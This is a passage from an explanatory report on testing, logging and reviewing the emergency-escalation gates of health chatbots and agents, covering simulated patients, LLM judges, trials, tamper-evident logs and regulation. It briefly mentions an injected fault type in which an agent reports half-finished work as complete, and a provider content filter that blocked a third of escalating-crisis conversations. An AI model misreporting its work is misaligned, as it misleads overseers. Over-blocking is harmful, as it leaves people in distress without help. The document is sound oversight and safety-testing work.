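A clean test does not prove that the gate never misses. Let *p* be the true miss rate. The chance that *n* independent trials contain no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is about −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − p) is about −p. So the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

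To show a miss rate below 1%, a team therefore needs about 300 trials without a miss. That means 9,000 trials across the 30 cells, or 36,000 if each of the four wordings is tested separately. Much smaller tests are common. The classifier behind Sona's alerts caught all 58 active crises in its outside test, but that result is still consistent with a miss rate as high as about 5%.

With one miss in a cell, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the team needs about 475 trials in that cell to stay below 1%. With two misses, it needs about 630. A gate that misses 1 case in 1,000 has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a miss, but only about 1 chance in 8,000 of completing all 9,000 without one. Requiring no misses anywhere would therefore almost certainly reject a very good gate, and the team might be tempted to explain away the misses it found. It is better to decide beforehand how to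 respond to a miss. One reasonable rule is to find the cause, fix it and repeat the cell with new conversations, since the developers have now seen the old ones.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent, and 300 runs of one script are not. Errors tend to cluster in particular cases. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots rated an emergency as less urgent than it was 23 times, and all 23 errors came from 9 of the 28 emergency cases. A test that left out those nine cases would have found no errors. The 300 conversations should therefore differ in the person, the symptom and the wording.

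A team can reduce the work by testing separately whether an alarm stops the agent in every phase and whether the gate detects the danger. The orchestrator's routing is ordinary software, so the team can test the stop by forcing an alarm in each of the 30 cells, with each fault from the list, and repeating this a few times to catch timing errors. To test detection, the team can run 300 conversations for each combination of trigger and wording, spread evenly over the five phases. With six triggers and four wordings, this takes 7,200 conversations, a fifth of the full number.

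The saving depends on the gate detecting a trigger about equally well in every phase. If the gate misses no triggers in 60 conversations for a phase, that only shows that its miss rate there is below 5%. If the misses are concentrated in one phase, the team has to run more trials for that phase. The team also needs a separate sample to measure false alarms, because estimating a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 harmless conversations.

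### Simulated patients and automated judges

Nobody can hold thousands of test conversations by hand, so teams use one language model to play the patients and another to judge the results. Mittal and colleagues did this with the Kenyan agent, while Zheng and colleagues' benchmark used fixed scripts. In *MATRIX*, Lim, He and colleagues (2025) checked more thoroughly than most whether the simulated patient and the judge performed well.

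MATRIX has three parts. The first is a library of things that can go wrong when an agent takes a medical history. AI developers, a clinician and a safety specialist listed 17 kinds of patient input, such as small talk or an emergency, and 28 ways the agent should behave in response. They applied SHARD to those behaviours and identified 40 hazardous scenarios. The second part is a simulated patient, and the third is a judge that labels each finished conversation as safe or hazardous.

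To validate the judge, Lim and colleagues used a language model to create 240 conversations across ten specialties. They made 80 safe conversations and had the model insert a hazard into two copies of each. Ten clinicians each labelled 24 conversations under the same criteria as the judge. Sensitivity below is the share of hazardous conversations that the judge flagged, and specificity is the share of safe ones that it passed.

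| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well as the clinicians, and Lim and colleagues chose it as the judge. However, by the rule of three, even a perfect score on 160 hazardous conversations is consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 2%. A model inserted the hazards, which may make them easier to spot than natural ones. Only one clinician labelled each conversation, so the study could not measure how often clinicians disagree.

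Specificity matters more than these results suggest, because two thirds of these conversations were hazardous and a decent agent will fail far less often. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of 9,000 test conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro would flag nearly all 90 failures, but also 16% of the other 8,910 conversations, or about 1,426. Only 6% of its flags would be real failures. Reviewing all the flags would take 126 hours at five minutes each, which is roughly the time the clinicians needed. GPT-4.1 would produce about half as many flags but miss seven of the 90 failures.

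The team can avoid most of this work when testing the interruption, because ordinary code can check the log to see whether the orchestrator recorded an interruption, blocked the tools and alerted a nurse. The team needs a judge mainly to assess wording, for example whether a check-in question asked directly about suicide.

The simulated patient needs checking too. Llama 3.3 70B followed its instructions in every scenario at the lowest randomness setting, but in only 71% at the highest. If a simulated patient omits the chest pain it was told to mention, the agent will be right to continue, but the test will record a missed escalation. Before counting any result, the team should confirm that the dangerous message appeared in the conversation.

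The realism of simulated patients is harder to establish. Lim and colleagues showed 13 members of the public four pairs of transcripts, each with one simulated and one real patient. In three of the four pairs, most participants thought the simulated conversation was more realistic. They disagreed about why, as some found short answers lifelike while others expected a real patient to ramble. Lim and colleagues concluded that a test should include many kinds of patient instead of looking for one ideal simulation.

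They then used MATRIX to test five models acting as the clinician: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3 (70B and 8B). Each model faced 14 hazards in ten specialties, with three runs of each combination, for a total of 2,100 conversations. Although their instructions included guidelines for emergencies, the models correctly handled only 18% of emergencies within the scope of the conversation and 33% of those outside it. By comparison, they avoided falsely claiming to be human 81% of the time. The judge's mistakes cannot explain the low emergency scores, because even if it wrongly failed 16% of good conversations here as well, the true figures would be about 21% and 39%. All five models are now old, and a current one would probably do better. Emergencies are still worth reporting separately, since scores vary so much between hazards that an agent can have a respectable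 average while failing most emergencies.

### The AMIE trial

Simulations cannot show how real patients behave, so the next step is a small release under close supervision. The best-documented example is the trial of AMIE at the Boston clinic, which ran from April to November 2025. The study team trained seven physicians to stop a chat on any of the four grounds described earlier, and the physicians took turns watching the conversations live. After each chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

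Brodeur and colleagues also planned a pause in recruitment after the first ten patients, so that staff could review all the data, including the transcripts, and check that the supervision worked. They changed nothing and resumed recruitment. Other teams should plan a similar pause and set the number of patients before they start, because a team pleased with its early results might be reluctant to pause.

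The supervisors stopped none of the 100 completed conversations, but they spoke to the patient on three occasions. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected an error by AMIE, which had treated a past operation as still to come. An unsupervised agent would need a safety gate in situations like the first two, which a count of stops alone would have missed.

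None of the 100 conversations was stopped, so the upper limit on the share that would need a stop is about 3% among similar patients. Halfway through, the team switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. Each version therefore had only about 50 conversations, which raises the limit for each to about 6%. A team should repeat the tests in its matrix after any change to the model, the instructions, the trigger list or the alert service.

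The trial provides very little evidence about how well AMIE catches emergencies. Clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Nobody went from the chat to an emergency department, so there were no emergencies from which to calculate a miss rate. Brodeur and colleagues state that AMIE's handling of emergencies in the real world remains unstudied. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed what they wrote. They had to use a computer, whereas many patients would use a released agent on their phones.

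The 100 conversations also exclude those that broke down. Of the 114 patients who started, five could not finish because the system failed, and seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol. Excluding these conversations is sensible when studying the quality of a medical history, but a test of an interruption should include them, because a patient may mention chest pain just before the connection drops.

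A larger trial of the same kind would not solve the problem quickly. If 1 conversation in 1,000 involves an emergency, a team would need about 300,000 conversations to see 300 emergencies. Live supervision on that scale is impractical. Brodeur and colleagues mention a lighter arrangement at the company Alan, where a physician must rate each of its health chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. That could catch poor advice, but it is too slow for the man in the refill case. For rare emergencies, a team has to rely mostly on simulated conversations, with drills to test the staff and a supervised release to find problems nobody thought to simulate.

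### What outsiders found in released products

Outside researchers can test a released product without the developer's help. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health between January 9 and 11, 2026, after its launch on January 7, according to NDTV. In their study log, they listed the underlying model as GPT-5-mini with thinking. Part of the test covered the crisis banner, the product's nearest equivalent to an interruption.

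The researchers wrote seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, with and without medical measurements such as blood results. They ran each of the 14 versions 16 times, always in a new chat, while varying details such as the patient's race and gender. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses. It appeared at least once for only 4 of the 14 versions, and every time for only 2. It never appeared for five of the six versions in which the patient had identified a method.

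Ramaswamy and colleagues' results also show that repeating runs is a poor substitute for varying the cases. For 12 of the 14 versions, the banner appeared in all 16 runs or in none. The 15 runs after the first therefore added almost nothing for those versions, and the 224 responses are closer to 14 independent observations than to 224.

For a patient with passive suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 2 of 32 responses, but at most one of the 32 recommended care that was too slow. The written reply and the banner can evidently fail separately, so a test needs to score both. The study's format was artificial because the prompt required a single letter for the level of urgency, even if the model would normally have asked a question first. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* challenges the study's results for emergencies for this reason. The objection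 applies less to the banner, which was not part of the answer the prompt asked for.

DistressBench, from October 2026, covers many more models. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. A language model drafted most of the lists of criteria for a good reply to each conversation, weighted by importance, and the clinicians and counsellors finalised all of them. Rein and colleagues ran 25 models three times each, and a panel of three language models scored the final replies. Muse Spark 1.2 did best, meeting 88.4% of the weighted criteria. The median was 71.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%, mainly because it often failed to detect the crisis.

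The finding most relevant to an escalation path is that, in 35.3% of conversations where the reply fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one action that the clinicians had specified for getting the person help, such as naming a particular crisis service. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete cases and found that most still offered a route to human help, but 18% had none in the final reply and 5.5% had none anywhere in the conversation. This suggests rates of roughly 6% and 2% across all the recognised crises.

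Those smaller figures would still be serious in a health agent. In about a fifth of the incomplete multi-turn cases, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the final reply. This is another reason for the orchestrator to keep the crisis number on the screen instead of relying on the model to include it in each reply.

One model in the test returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a content filter. The filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which the user's distress was escalating but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A benchmark that rewards refusals would count each empty reply as a success. A team whose gate runs on a similar service could lose the gate's verdicts in these same conversations, so the fault list should include real crisis messages sent through the provider's filter.

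DistressBench is a limited guide to any particular product. The conversations are simulated, in English, and assume American crisis services. Longer replies tend to score higher, and adjusting for length moves the leading model to seventh place. The models also ran with a standard instruction for a helpful assistant, without the gate or the instructions that a health agent would have.

Even results from testing the right model may not apply to the product people use. Most evaluators reach a model through its API, the connection that lets software send it messages directly, while most consumers use an app with its own instructions and filters. Transluce obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how the API and the apps differ. The builders of a health agent don't need special access to test their own product, so they can run the final round of tests through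 the released app, on an ordinary phone, with the alerts going to the staff on duty that day.

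## Recording interruptions, reviewing them and reporting them

Once patients are using the agent, real interruptions are the best evidence of how well the escalation path works. To learn from them, a team needs a reliable record of each one. It also has to review conversations that the gate did not interrupt, and some laws require it to keep logs or report incidents.

### The event record

A reviewer should be able to reconstruct what happened from the event record without asking anyone. The table lists the record's fields, with the values for the refill case.

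| Field | Reviewer's question | Entry in the refill case |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How fast did the system react? | Message received 14:06:10.0. Interruption recorded 14:06:10.8 |
| Phase | What was the agent doing? | Wrap-up |
| Triggering text | What did the person write? | "Can I collect from a different pharmacy? Also my chest has felt tight since this morning, probably from moving furniture" |
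| Gate version and verdict | Which rules applied, and what did the gate find? | Gate 3.2, trigger list 14. Phrase rules: no match. Language model: new chest tightness, full stop |
| Withheld reply | What was the agent about to write? | "Of course! I can move your order to" (unfinished, not shown) |
| Cancelled actions | What work was under way? | Pharmacy change blocked. Tablet order suspended. Inactivity timer cancelled |
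| Message shown | What did the person see? | Chest symptom message, version 5, on screen at 14:06:10.9 |
| Alert | Whom did the system contact? | Duty nurse, 14:06:10.8. Patient's next message added 14:06:25 |
| Human response | Who took the case, and what did they do? | Nurse accepted 14:06:48 and phoned 14:07:20. Patient answered and agreed to call an ambulance |
| Outcome | What happened to the person? | Emergency department examined him, sent him home and started a new medicine |
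| Release | Who let the agent resume, and on what terms? | Duty nurse, 19:20. Restart at "confirm dose". Concern open until her call at 10:00 tomorrow |

The withheld reply is easy to leave out of the record, but it shows whether the agent itself had detected the danger. Here the agent had missed it and was moving the order, so the gate was the man's only protection.

The version numbers help explain the gate's decision if somebody asks about it months later. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that checks an AI agent's proposed actions in hospital coordination work, such as finding a nursing facility for a patient who is ready for discharge. With every decision, it stores the exact version of the checking software and of the rules. It also fixes a snapshot of the patient's data before the agent proposes anything, so that a reviewer judges the decision by the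 data available at the time. In the refill case, the man's assurance that he was fine came 15 seconds after the decision, so it has no bearing on whether the gate was right to stop.

Reviewers should add their own judgement as a separate entry, marked correct, false alarm or unclear. A harmless diagnosis does not make an interruption a false alarm. If the hospital had found a strained muscle, the man would still have needed someone to check.

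### Opening the record at the trigger

The orchestrator should create the record when the gate fires and add to it as the case develops. If it writes the record only after a completed handoff, reviewers lose the cases they could learn most from. In the invented test in the previous section, 240 of 297 interruptions led to a completed handoff, so the other 57 would go unrecorded.

An open record is also useful during the emergency. If the orchestrator crashes halfway through a handoff, it can find the unfinished case when it restarts.

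Saving the record must never delay the response. Speed is unlikely to be a problem, since adding an entry to ClinGuard's log took a median of less than 0.04 milliseconds in bench tests. If storage fails, the orchestrator should still alert the nurse, keep the entries in a temporary store and copy them to the log later.

### Making changes to the log visible

After a death, someone may have a reason to alter the record. An append-only log accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. If a nurse enters the wrong time, she adds a correction and both entries remain.

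An administrator with enough access could still get round that rule, and a hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different code. Each entry's hash also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(text of entry n + hash of entry n − 1)

If the nurse accepted the alert at 14:16 and someone later changes the recorded time to 14:06, the entry no longer matches its hash, and an automatic check finds it. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate that hash and every later one.

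Someone who controls the whole log can alter it, so Wu and colleagues claim only that their log is tamper-evident. They require the hospital to publish the latest hash regularly to an outside party, to use storage that accepts each entry only once, and to give an oversight body a read-only copy. The interval between publications matters because, if a clinic published the hash once a day and had neither of the other protections, someone could delete the record of a bad afternoon before the next hash went out.

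Metere's security framework keeps a similar log. Its 95 simulated attacks include cutting off part of the log and changing the order of entries. The framework also cleans each entry before saving it, because outside text can contain characters that look like a new log entry. A health agent needs this protection too, because its log includes what patients type.

A hash chain does not check whether an entry is true. If the nurse writes that she spoke to the man when she did not, the chain preserves the false statement. The software should therefore record the facts itself where possible, such as when the phone call started and how long it lasted.

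### Closing the loop at Sona

Even a secure log is of little use if staff leave it incomplete. At Sona, clinicians had to document every attempt to reach a person and its outcome, and the software kept prompting them until they did. Glasner and colleagues report that all 365 alerts across the two phases had a documented outcome and a full sequence of attempts.

Other services could copy this method cheaply, but it only guarantees that staff finish the documentation. For most people with an alert, staff documented that nobody had reached them. A record therefore needs separate fields for whether staff tried to reach the person and whether a human did reach them. If someone has described a plan and then doesn't answer the phone, the concern should stay open even when the paperwork is complete.

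Besides the missing outreach times in phase 2, the documentation did not specify the contact method for 7 of the 98 successful contacts. Software that records the time and method when a clinician presses "call" or "text" would prevent both gaps.

Sona's alerts go through the company's own system, which does not use the standard formats for exchanging data with outside health records. The person's regular doctor may never find out about an alert unless somebody tells them. The record should therefore show whom the staff have informed.

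### Finding the cases the gate missed

A team that reviews only interruptions can count its false alarms but not its missed escalations, because a missed escalation leaves no event record.

Suppose an agent holds 100,000 conversations a month, of which 100 involve an emergency. The gate catches 90 of these and raises 650 false alarms. A reviewer who reads only the 740 interruption records will see 90 correct stops and 650 needless ones, but none of the ten missed emergencies, which are among the other 99,260 conversations. The reviewer may well conclude that the gate is too sensitive.

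If reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 of those conversations, they have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten missed emergencies. If they find none, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the proportion of missed emergencies at 0.3% of conversations, which would still allow for nearly 300 a month.

A targeted search finds more misses. Suppose a slower model rechecks every uninterrupted conversation at a much lower threshold and flags 2,000, including eight of the ten misses. Reviewers who read half of the flagged conversations will find about four. The team still needs a random sample, because it can catch a kind of failure that the slower model also misses.

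Some evidence of missed interruptions comes from outside the transcripts, such as patient complaints or a nurse hearing that someone went to hospital after a chat. Live supervisors also notice problems. AMIE's supervisors stopped no chats but raised possible emergencies with patients afterwards. Whoever finds a missed interruption should open an event record by hand and mark the message that should have triggered the gate.

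### Grow Therapy's review of 350,000 conversations

Grow Therapy combines targeted and random review. Over about ten months, its coach held 352,649 conversations, and a separate language model scored every one for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a subset. They prioritized safety events and sampled low-scoring and unusually long conversations at higher rates. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline.

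Scult and colleagues argue against having a clinician review every reply. They cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching for rare events beyond 30 minutes. As an agent improves, its errors become rarer, and a clinician who reads every reply is more likely to miss them.

Reviewers confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. The scoring model clearly helps them find problems, but this ratio alone does not show how many problems it overlooks. Let *f* be the share of conversations that the model flags. If problems are four times as common in that group, it contains this share of all problems:

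4f / (4f + 1 − f) = 4f / (1 + 3f)

If the model flags 10% of conversations, those conversations contain 31% of the problems. Reviewers see the other 69% only if the random sample includes them. The model would have to flag 20% of conversations to cover half of the problems. Scult and colleagues describe the share they captured as "substantial" without giving a figure. The ratio also refers to low quality in general, so it may be quite different for missed emergencies.

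The review led to changes in the gate, including the recalibration for panic symptoms mentioned earlier. Scult and colleagues report that this reduced needless stops without weakening the detection of real concerns, but they publish no numbers for either result. A team can easily show that needless stops fell, but to show that detection did not suffer, it would have to run hundreds of real or simulated crises through both versions of the gate.

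Reviewers also found that the coach tended to take the client's side in conflicts with other people. This was partly because its memory held too much earlier conversation, and the problem lessened when the team shortened the memory. Shortening a safety gate's memory could be dangerous because the gate needs the client's history, so the agent and the gate should have separate memory settings.

Low automated scores were less likely to mean a real problem when the gate had intervened. In many such conversations, the intervention had already moved the client towards more suitable help before a reviewer saw the conversation. A team that judged its gate by automated scores alone might therefore count useful interventions as failures.

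Three of the paper's five authors work for Grow Therapy, one advises it, and one collaborates with it on research. The paper is a useful description of a working process, but weak evidence that the process keeps clients safe.

### When a review should restrict the agent

Some findings call for more than a new threshold. If the alert channel has been failing since Friday, the agent should not go on talking to patients while staff look for the cause. ClinGuard deals with such problems through a circuit breaker, which reduces what the agent may do on its own. Each type of task has one of three levels:

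- **Level 0.** The agent drafts actions but carries none of them out.
- **Level 1.** A human approves each action.
- **Level 2.** The agent carries out certain low-risk administrative actions by itself.

When warning signs appear, the breaker automatically lowers the level and sends the remaining work to people. It responds immediately to signs such as a failed delivery or a missing acknowledgement, but assesses slower trends, such as growing differences between groups of patients, over a longer period.

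For these trends, ClinGuard uses a cumulative sum, a standard method that adds up small departures from normal. A simple version is:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − m − k)

Here *x* is today's count, *m* is the normal daily count and *k* is an allowance for chance. The breaker trips when *S* reaches a set limit. Suppose the first nurse normally misses one alert a day, and the clinic sets *k* at 0.5 and the limit at 4. If the nurse misses 2, 3, 2 and 3 alerts on four successive days, *S* rises to 0.5, 2, 2.5 and then 4. The breaker trips on the fourth day, although no single day looked alarming. A single day with four missed alerts would raise *S* only to 2.5, and *S* would then fall over the following normal days.

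The team should act on a single missed emergency without waiting for a trend. If a routing fault caused the miss, the same fault will affect the next patient, so the team should immediately close the affected phase or put the whole agent into restricted mode. If an unusual phrase caused it, the team can usually keep the service running while correcting the gate.

ClinGuard also requires staff to investigate if its checks start approving everything and nobody has recently changed the rules. A health team could do the same when a gate that normally stops 20 conversations a day has stopped none for several days.

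Loosening a restriction on the agent should take longer than imposing one. In ClinGuard, a changed rule first has to pass tests on stored cases, which show what the new version would newly block or allow. It then runs for a while without affecting real work. Event records can supply the stored cases. For example, before a team relaxes its threshold for panic symptoms, it can run last year's real emergencies through the new version.

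The evidence for ClinGuard so far comes from bench tests, not live care. Wu and colleagues inserted five kinds of fault into the agent's proposals, such as reporting half-finished work as complete. The checks caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in one set of patient data and 87.4% of 500 in another. The team derived the faults from the system's own rules, so natural errors may be harder to catch. None of the proposals reached approval, partly because the patient data lacked required forms, so it is unknown how reliably the system lets good work through. Wu and colleagues propose a trial at Duke University's hospitals.

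### What the law requires

Several laws require logs, crisis protocols or incident reports, but few agents fall under all of them. The California and New York entries describe the laws as enacted in 2025.

| Law | Agents it covers | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Systems for listed uses, including emergency patient triage | Logs, human oversight and incident reports | 2 December 2027 |
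| EU AI Act, Annex I | AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs outside assessment | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | A published crisis protocol and a yearly report | 1 January 2026; reports from 1 July 2027 |
| New York's AI companion law | Chatbots that simulate a sustained human relationship | A protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 5 November 2025 |
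| EU Medical Device Regulation | Software with a medical purpose | Reports of serious incidents | Already applies |
| US medical device reporting rule | Software that counts as a device under US law | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Already applies |

The AI Act requires logging and human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to override its output or stop it. An automatic safety gate does not meet this requirement by itself, so staff also need a way to stop the agent manually.

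Article 26 covers organisations, such as the clinic in the refill case, that use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately, starting with the provider.

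IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart does not prove human oversight. An organisation needs to show a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A clinic with good event records already has much of this evidence.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to the dates in the table but did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26. The duties apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only once their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission may limit some duties for products such as medical devices if existing product law gives equivalent protection.

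It is less clear which health agents count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the two routes in the table. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the draft lists systems that prioritise emergency department patients as high-risk and excludes tools for managing appointments. The firm adds that a chatbot could be in scope if it judges the urgency of a mental health crisis and directs the response. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, quotes a passage stating that emergency triage systems may also qualify as medical devices.

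This makes the refill agent hard to classify. Renewing prescriptions looks administrative, but the gate flags patients who may have an emergency, and a regulator might regard that as triage. The final guidelines ought to settle whether it is, because it would be perverse if a clinic left out the gate to stay in a lower risk class.

The California and New York laws probably cover the coaching app if it remembers users and builds a relationship with them, but probably not the refill agent. Both laws require the operator to refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, but neither requires a warm handoff. New York also requires the operator to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

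California's yearly report goes to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. It must contain the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and a description of the operator's protocols, but no personal information about users. The number of referrals alone could be misleading. A company whose gate misses half of all crises will report fewer referrals than a similar company whose gate catches them, and the figure does not show whether anyone reached help.

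Illinois, Nevada and Utah go further, according to Scult and colleagues, and restrict or ban AI chatbots in mental healthcare. A company therefore has to check whether it may offer its agent there at all.

Medical device rules apply if the manufacturer intends the agent for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. In the EU, the manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. In the United States, manufacturers usually have 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

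Both sets of rules cover some near misses. If a gate misses chest pain and the patient survives by luck, the failure may still be reportable because it could have led to death. The time limit starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident, which could be when a reviewer reads the transcript. Reviewers therefore need to know whom to tell, and to tell them that same day.

### Privacy of the records

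Event records contain highly sensitive messages. Searching for missed cases also means that strangers read conversations in which nothing went wrong. Fewer reviews would protect privacy better but leave more failures undiscovered, so a team should try to reveal less in each review.

One way is to limit what each person can see. At Grow Therapy, only designated quality reviewers and the client's own therapist may read a conversation. A team can go further by giving people only the fields they need. The duty nurse needs a name and a phone number. A reviewer needs the conversation and its history but usually not the name, and an engineer tracing a routing fault may need only times and actions. The system should also log who opens each record. Metere notes that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires such audit controls.

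An append-only log conflicts with a duty to delete personal data. One solution is to store the person's words separately and put only their hash in the log. The team can then delete the words without breaking the log's hash chain. Short messages are easy to guess from their hashes, so the system should add a random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text.

The team can also keep different fields for different lengths of time. A referral in January 2026 counts towards the California report due 18 months later, in July 2027, but the report requires only the number of referrals, not what the person wrote. The team could delete the text once the review, any investigation and any legal duty to keep it have ended, and keep the trigger type, times and outcome for longer.

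Before people start typing, a notice should tell them who may read the conversation, why, and how long the service keeps it. Under Article 26, organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make or support decisions about people must tell those people. Notice can also build trust. One Sona participant told interviewers that knowing about the monitoring "made me respect the app more", and another was reassured that a human was involved. But these were two of seven paid volunteers from a study of people who had agreed to take part. Someone like the woman in the coaching case might read the same notice and decide not to mention her thoughts.

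A false alarm can also leave a note about suicide in someone's file. The person should be able to see the entry and add a correction, and the reviewer's finding should appear next to the original alert in every copy of the record. The service should ask the person before it shows any of this in a shared patient portal, because an abusive partner may have the password.
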